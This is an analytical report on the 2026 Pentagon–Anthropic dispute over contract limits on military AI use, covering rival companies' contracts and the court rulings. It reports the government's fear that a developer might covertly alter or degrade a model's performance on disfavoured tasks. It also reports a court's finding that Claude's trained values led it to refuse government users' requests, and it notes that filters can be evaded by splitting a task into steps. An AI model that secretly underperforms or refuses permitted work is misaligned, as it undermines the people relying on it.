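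This defence works if the concern is that a supplier might withdraw, but not if it is sabotage, the danger that Section 3252 describes. If the Pentagon had believed that Anthropic might plant hidden faults in its models, forcing the company to keep making them would have left that danger in place and made the supplier resentful. The California court reasoned similarly, treating the threat to use the Act as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. The six-month phase-out raises the same problem less severely, though the Pentagon could answer that it had no replacement ready.

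### The Pentagon's case

The posts by Trump and Hegseth are mostly abuse, but they also contain a serious argument. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". An officer who uses force unlawfully can face a court martial, while a software executive answers to a board and investors, will probably know little about the operation, and does not have to explain to anyone's family why a tool was unavailable.

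The argument is stronger in combat. A commander already has to decide whether an action is lawful, with help from lawyers and established rules. Anthropic's terms add a second test, whose meaning depends partly on what the company intended when it drafted them. An officer who is unsure whether a defensive system counts as "autonomous" might hesitate or switch the tool off to be safe, and either could lead to deaths. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations.

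The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic made this worse. When the dispute began, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers with a model running on its classified systems, according to Markey and Van Hollen. Without an alternative supplier, a restriction that would otherwise be a nuisance becomes a constraint on the whole force. Michael later admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

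Parnell also said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon was defending its authority to decide, not a plan to use AI in either way. But it was asking Anthropic to accept a statement of present intentions in place of a contractual promise. A spokesman's denial is not binding, and a later secretary could become interested in either use without telling Anthropic or the public.

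All of this is a strong case for buying AI from another company. It is a much weaker case for cutting off the Department of Veterans Affairs' access to Claude, since no commander depends on what that department uses, or for making a contractor change the software in its payroll office. To justify penalties that broad, the Pentagon needed to show that Anthropic was dangerous as well as inconvenient.

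### The Michael memorandum

Michael tried to show this in the four pages he completed on 2 March, which contain the government's whole written rationale. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaved during military operations if the company felt that someone had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its maker introduces new data.

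He then described how a manageable business negotiation had, in his view, become an "unacceptable national security threat". He said Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for what he called an approval role in operational decisions. In the final weeks, he said, it used the talks for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, by his account, its leadership questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that its existing terms allowed.

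The government's lawyers stopped making the technical argument that Anthropic could access a model already running on Pentagon systems. The four steps in Michael's account are not technical. In his account, Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon, said so publicly, and once asked a question.

His argument about trust is better than his evidence for it. The buyer of such an opaque product depends partly on the good faith of whoever trained it. Anthropic openly trains Claude to have values and believes some lawful uses of Claude are wrong. The government argued in court that such a company could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral judgements. A model trained this way might perform slightly worse on tasks its maker disliked, and testers might miss the difference. A cautious buyer could reasonably go elsewhere because of this risk.

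The California court pointed out, however, that this danger would have existed even if Anthropic had signed everything on 27 February. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, which treated a signature as the solution. The judge also found that the government had identified no specific reason to believe that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with the Pentagon's operations. The remaining concern was a loss of trust, which Michael attributed largely to the company's statements.

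### Reactions in Congress

Markey and Van Hollen, both Democrats, sent their letter on the day of the deadline. They called the Pentagon's threats "a chilling abuse of government power" and argued that the real aim was to make Anthropic surrender. They connected the demand to the administration's record on surveillance, including licence plate readers, facial recognition and the scanning of social media. They said they had written to other departments about this surveillance and received almost no answers. They asked Hegseth to negotiate enforceable safeguards with all the Pentagon's AI contractors, which would have shifted the dispute away from one company's terms.

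The senators also claimed that the Constitution already guarantees the safeguards Anthropic wanted. Amodei did not go that far, and accepted that the government may lawfully buy much of the data that worried him. If the Constitution clearly prohibited surveillance using such data, an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude it too, and Anthropic and the government would have had less to disagree about.

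Senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, sent a separate letter that day urging a settlement, according to Breaking Defense, which cited Axios. Neither letter had legal force, and Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions that afternoon.

### Talks that outlived the punishment

Negotiations continued after the decision that Hegseth had called final. On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as hostile. On the morning of 4 March, the day the company received the designation letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time.

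The judge concluded that the government had pursued two courses at once and would probably have made a quiet deal with the company after punishing it in public. Michael may also have hoped to use the designation as leverage, or his colleagues may have failed to coordinate. In any of these cases, a senior official was willing to keep using Claude if the wording was acceptable.

An internal note by Amodei probably made the dispute worse. On 27 February, shortly after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, he suggested to his staff that Anthropic was being punished for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". The note leaked on 4 March. The next day the Pentagon announced the designation and Amodei apologised, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael later cited the note in court as a reason for distrust, but nothing suggests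 that he had seen it when he wrote his memorandum.

### Mythos

The government had a new reason to talk to Anthropic five weeks after the ban, when the company announced on 7 April that it would provide Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, to organisations that wanted to defend their software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as productive. News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, had begun deploying it.

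The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would do this with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that building a model into a system that helps direct strikes requires much more trust than using Mythos to search the government's own software for flaws. Officials can check each flaw themselves, so a dishonest answer would do limited harm. But the Pentagon's order of 5 March covered all its systems and networks and did not distinguish between these uses.

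In practice, the policy was muddled. In June, agency technology leaders complained that the White House had not told them clearly how to obtain or use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA, the government's main signals intelligence agency, lost access to a version called Mythos 5 because of the dispute over the designation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). That same week, Anthropic began restoring access for selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). So by the summer the government was helping to decide who could use Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model while the NSA was partly cut off from it.

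### Leaving Claude

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than the six months Trump had set. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the armed forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran in mid-March, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the switch could not begin for more than a month. The military's wartime reliance on a company alleged to be a saboteur shows how useful Claude was and how exposed the Pentagon had become to one supplier.

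Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre ran in Spanish (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Six days later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon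 has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Sankar's company sells the system, so he had good reason to say that the change went smoothly. Michael was also positive, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less impressed with the government's tools. The official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which prevent users from building AI agents or connecting the models to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's replacements.

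The designation under Section 4713 remained in force that autumn. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

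## What rival AI companies agreed to

On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard and agreed to put its model, Grok, on the military's classified systems, where Claude had until then been the only model. The Pentagon therefore had a possible replacement when Hegseth told Amodei the next day that it had many other vendors. But defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of its work, so the Pentagon was also pressing OpenAI and Google to sign.

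Bishop Tighe said that commercial pressure and geopolitical rivalry both shape AI. In this dispute, much of the commercial pressure came from rivals willing to supply what Anthropic would not.

### OpenAI's agreement

Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei, although Axios had reported earlier approaches from the Pentagon. Altman told officials that OpenAI, like Anthropic, did not want its models used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons, and he argued against designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm on 27 February and announced a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon hours later.

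OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains contract extracts, posted on 28 February, and language the company added on 2 March after heavy criticism. These terms compare with Anthropic's position as follows:

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No open-ended "all lawful uses" term, but no bans beyond the two limits | "All lawful purposes" |
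| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Other decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
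| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes for itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human decision on each attack, so a weapon that chose its own targets could comply with both the directive and the contract, though Anthropic's limit would have ruled it out.

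OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in data centres, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for one that still has it, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the coordinates.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They give the date of the weapons directive in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to department policy without a date.

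*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics of the first version pointed out that the government considers it legal to buy Americans' data in bulk and analyse it. This was also Amodei's main example of what the law fails to prevent. The March amendment addresses this by prohibiting deliberate monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

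Read plainly, the ban is stricter than Anthropic's limit, because the monitoring does not have to be "mass". An analyst who used ChatGPT and purchased phone records to profile even one person at a political meeting would be in breach. But the ban begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. It also covers only intentional surveillance. Metz cites legal experts who think the Pentagon could still analyse data about Americans that it had picked up while monitoring foreigners.

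This ambiguity may explain how OpenAI and the Pentagon could both sign. OpenAI could tell its staff and customers that it had a ban on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal anyway, could say that the law was still the only limit. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold whatever the law allowed. But if the plain reading is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI nearly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Metz reports that some observers took this as a sign of political motives.

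The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. For now, this excludes some of the agencies most likely to use them for surveillance.

### Who can enforce it

OpenAI claims that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the software that checks a model's requests and answers. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them while the Pentagon is using the model. OpenAI criticised other AI companies for weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism applies to Claude Gov, where Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce the two limits.

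If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more practical control over how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic ever had. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's fear that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or the rest of the contract may limit what OpenAI is allowed to do with its filters.

An analyst can still get around filters by splitting a forbidden job into steps that look routine. If OpenAI found a breach, it could cancel the service and sue for damages, but it could not force the government to honor the contract, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Metz.

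The full contract is still secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, which run American operations around the world. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. That section might show whether OpenAI has as much control as it claims.

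Another released document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and later said it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Neither has released the final text. Anthropic also advertised that Claude Gov refuses less, so a low refusal rate would not be unusual in itself. But a company that presents its filters as a safeguard has more to explain if its customer asked for a model that seldom refuses.

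### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's reply

Amodei criticized the deal before OpenAI had published any of it. In an internal memo of 27 February that later leaked, he called it "80% safety theater", meaning that most of the safeguards would reassure people without protecting anyone. The memo was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. TechRadar reported that he accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse, and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

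Amodei also called OpenAI's staff "gullible". This annoyed some people who had sympathised with Anthropic, because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's two limits. In his apology for the memo's tone, Amodei said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not withdraw the criticism.

Altman responded indirectly. Nolan reported that he called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI had already addressed the substance in its published statement, arguing that its contract gave better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. It also said that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

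Amodei was criticising the first version of a competitor's contract, so his memo is poor evidence about the amended one. But he was right to doubt the lawful-use wording. OpenAI effectively conceded that the first surveillance clause was not clear enough when it added a new one three days later.

### Google and the companies that followed

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The contract is not public, and its reported wording comes from a single source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. The Jerusalem Post carried the account, which Reuters could not verify. A separate source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios.

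By this account, both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. "Should not" normally expresses an expectation rather than the binding duty that "shall not" would create. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make properly supervised mass surveillance acceptable. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept control of its filters.

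Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something about domestic surveillance and that Google's did not (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undercut the guarantee. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

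In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Google could still decline to build particular systems, but it gave up most of its say over how the Pentagon used Gemini.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The first seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and discloses no other terms. xAI's contract for classified work is not public either.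 Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, thus accepted the standard Anthropic had refused.

On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The dispute had begun with talks about putting Claude on that platform.

### Employees and customers

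OpenAI faced the strongest reaction. At least one senior employee resigned, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300 per cent higher than before and that Claude briefly became the most popular app in the United States. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so the rate can quadruple without a company losing many of its users. Even so, OpenAI changed its contract within three days.

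Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies later supported Anthropic in a friend-of-the-court brief. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted their warning that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers.

Close to 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal when news of the deal leaked. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later put the number at about a thousand. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 per cent of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a bid to end the use of Google's AI by the Pentagon and the Israeli military. Union members are more likely than their colleagues to support such a campaign, so the vote does not show what DeepMind's staff as a whole think.

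Google did not back down this time. In 2018 it had decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Employees now had less leverage. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. Google could also point out that its competitors had already signed.

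### What one refusal can achieve

The argument that Anthropic's refusal was futile rests on how the Pentagon buys AI. When several models can do a task, the loosest contract determines what the Pentagon can do with them. If OpenAI's terms forbid an analyst to profile Americans from purchased data, the analyst's agency can use a supplier with weaker terms, so OpenAI's restriction protects nobody. The Pentagon has since made switching easier by spreading its work over many suppliers. Michael gave Vincent a sensible reason for this, unrelated to ethics, which is that the best model changes "every month" or perhaps every week. But using many suppliers also means that no single company can expect to have the leverage Anthropic had in February.

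If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to force a company to comply. But each company had a reason not to hold out, because it would lose the work if another signed first. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, which could have eased this problem. Google's reported contract suggests that the request did not help, though nobody has disclosed whether the Pentagon refused to offer Google those terms or Google did not insist on them.

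Even so, the refusal had some effect. Vincent reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude more than six months after the ban, so Claude was hard to replace even though other suppliers were willing. More importantly, the refusal probably improved OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added its ban on using purchased data while customers were comparing the two companies, and the ban addressed an objection Amodei had made publicly a few days earlier. If Anthropic had quietly signed in February, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish any of its contract, let alone amend it. Commercial pressure favoured restraint in this case, which complicates Tighe's claim that it pushes companies towards risk.

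That effect seems to have faded by late April, when Google accepted looser terms with less public attention. Competition was part of the reason, but so was the government's punishment of Anthropic. The Pentagon agreements announced in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, a modest sum for Google, whereas Anthropic had estimated that its punishment could cost it billions. Google could therefore argue credibly that refusing the clause carried serious legal and business risks. The penalties thus also weakened the position of companies that the government had not penalised.

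A law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, so it would not matter which company had the loosest contract. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing one. Advocacy groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less than five seconds to consider a strike can only rubber-stamp it.

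## What the courts decided about the pressure

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech and had no lawful basis for calling it a supply chain risk. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

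The courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes to different measures. But they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the difference in statutes does not explain that disagreement.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic twice on 3 March, once under Section 3252 and once under Section 4713. Section 4713, the newer law, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws overlap heavily, but the differences in their wording matter.

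| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available | Required | Required |
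| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review a Section 4713 decision. Congress barred every other court from reviewing these decisions, so Anthropic had to split its case. In San Francisco it could also challenge Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 designation, which was the most conventional of the government's measures and so the easiest to defend.

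### The March injunction

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation pending a final decision. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask the higher court for an emergency stay, which Lin later counted against it. By August the government had complied for five months and could name no resulting harm, so she refused to delay her final ruling even for a week. Her reasoning has some force, but less than it seems to, because the Section 4713 designation was in effect throughout and already let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts.

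Roger Parloff, who followed the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare, reported that both sides agreed Lin could decide the case on the written record without a trial. Lawyers call this summary judgment, and it is available when nobody disputes the facts that matter. The government hurt its case considerably by not contesting Anthropic's account of its own technology.

### Punishment for speech

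The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect.

The government argued that the case involved no speech, because Anthropic had turned down a contract term and a refusal to sign is commercial conduct. Lin cited two Supreme Court decisions in response. In *Janus* (2018), the justices recognised that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), they rejected the idea that a government could avoid a free speech claim by targeting a speaker's business relationships. Lin held that Anthropic's private and public arguments about what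 the state should do with powerful AI were protected speech.

Lin relied mainly on what officials had written to determine their motive. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private talks had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, Lin took the word to mean public pressure. The Michael memorandum, the Pentagon's written risk assessment, listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also thought announcing the penalty on social media before doing the paperwork made sense only as a way of making an example of the company.

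That moved the burden to the government, which had to prove that it *would* have taken the same measures without the speech, not just that it *could* have. Its best evidence was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the penalties came only when he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

Lin replied that the two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms for two years without causing distrust. She also argued that signing would not have removed the danger of secretly altered models, which the government had raised in court, so the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation.

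This last step is the weakest part of her reasoning. Lawyers devised that argument months later, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth thought in February. His ultimatum of 24 February let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting the clause, and did not demand that Amodei stop talking. Amodei's statement two days later contained both the refusal and the public criticism, so we cannot tell which of them provoked the punishment from the fact that it followed within a day.

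Her finding is more convincing when applied to the breadth of the measures. A dispute over a clause cannot explain why the measures covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. The government instead cited a loss of trust, which rested largely on what Anthropic had said.

The government asked Lin to apply a more lenient test, named after the 1968 case *Pickering*, which gives it extra room to act against the speech of its employees and contractors. She held that the test did not apply because it concerns how the government manages its own work, while a ban on private companies' dealings with each other is an exercise of power over the public. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the lenient test, because the measures went far beyond any identified risk.

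At the hearing, Lin had asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. Lin quoted the exchange as a sign of where the government's argument led.

### No chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles someone to notice and a hearing before the government takes away a protected interest. Damage to a person's reputation qualifies only if the person also loses a legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied it in 1971 to a law under which officials publicly posted the names of excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol.

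Anthropic's situation was similar. The government had called it a danger to the country and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Lin drew on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier in favour of the Chinese technology company Hesai. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and the judges held that the Pentagon should first have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. The government can skip that step in an emergency, for instance when a terrorist group might move its money, but it must show that the emergency existed.

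Lin found no sign of an emergency. The government had not claimed that secrecy prevented it from warning Anthropic, and it later filed the entire record on the public docket. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Given a warning, the company could have explained in a letter that it had no access to the deployed model. Instead, it learned the grounds for its designation only after it had sued.

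### What counts as sabotage

Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252. The section covers the risk that an *adversary* might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read this as a description of covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. The 2010 Senate committee report mentioned counterfeit and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Michael had reasoned that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this "triggers the legal definition" of a supply chain risk, but a supplier that states its terms openly and refuses to change them is not acting covertly.

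The government asked for the greatest possible deference to its prediction about risk. Lin said she would reach the same result even with that deference, because the government had given her no reason to suspect secret sabotage. She wrote that if being difficult or arrogant were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress placed on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. Six identical letters to congressional committees left out the legally required discussion of milder alternatives. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, provided this one while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had passed the job to his office. But nobody had amended the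 regulation, and Congress presumably did not want a negotiator in a commercial dispute to certify that the other side was a security threat.

The lack of evidence was a separate ground. Courts set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the stated reasons contradict the evidence or conceal the real ones. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the result. The government cited *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court accepted a decision by officials who had made their preference known beforehand, but those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

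The Pentagon's reasons also shifted. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates. The earlier danger would have been the Pentagon's best argument if it were real, so dropping it so soon suggests that nobody had checked it.

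Hegseth's ban on contractors was the easiest matter to decide, since the government conceded that no statute allowed it. Its lawyers asked Lin to accept that Hegseth could not have meant his post announcing the ban literally. She declined, because he had never withdrawn the post and it had led law firms to tell defence contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic lost in California

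Lin completely rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that neither any statute nor the Constitution gave the President power to order every agency to drop one company. She held that Anthropic's brief references to procurement laws and to Congress's control of spending did not establish this. She blocked Trump's order because it was retaliatory and gave the company no hearing. Her ruling would not directly bar a later president from issuing a similar order for a legitimate reason after giving notice.

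Anthropic also lost part of a claim that agencies had imposed unauthorised sanctions. It won against the Pentagon and eight others, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against the departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA, because the record did not show that their actions were final. This makes little practical difference, since the rulings on speech and due process also cover those five. A few bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, left the case because nobody had shown that they took part.

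### The Washington case before the ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three judges on the panel issued the order, including Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented.

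The appeals court heard argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, criticized Hegseth's decision, using the word "spectacular".

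Two days after the argument, the judges asked both sides for further written submissions. In early June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation and told the court it should decide the case anyway, MLex reported. Anthropic then had a second petition joined to the first, and the two sides exchanged another round of briefs over the summer.

Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. The signatories supporting Anthropic included retired officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, trade associations and a group of Catholic scholars. The imbalance shows how widely the designation had alarmed people outside the government, but judges do not decide cases by the number of briefs on each side, and it did not help the company.

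### The majority's reasoning

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, began with how Anthropic makes Claude. Besides setting terms of use, the company trains the model to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a constitution of principles. Katsas quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had listed "individual privacy and political freedom" among the values Claude learns to respect. He also quoted Amodei on giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

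Anthropic presents these statements as evidence of care, but a defence official may read them as a warning that a model with a character of its own might refuse a lawful order. Katsas wrote that restrictions of this kind had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He also mentioned a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. This left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed, which in his view was a risk that Section 4713 covers.

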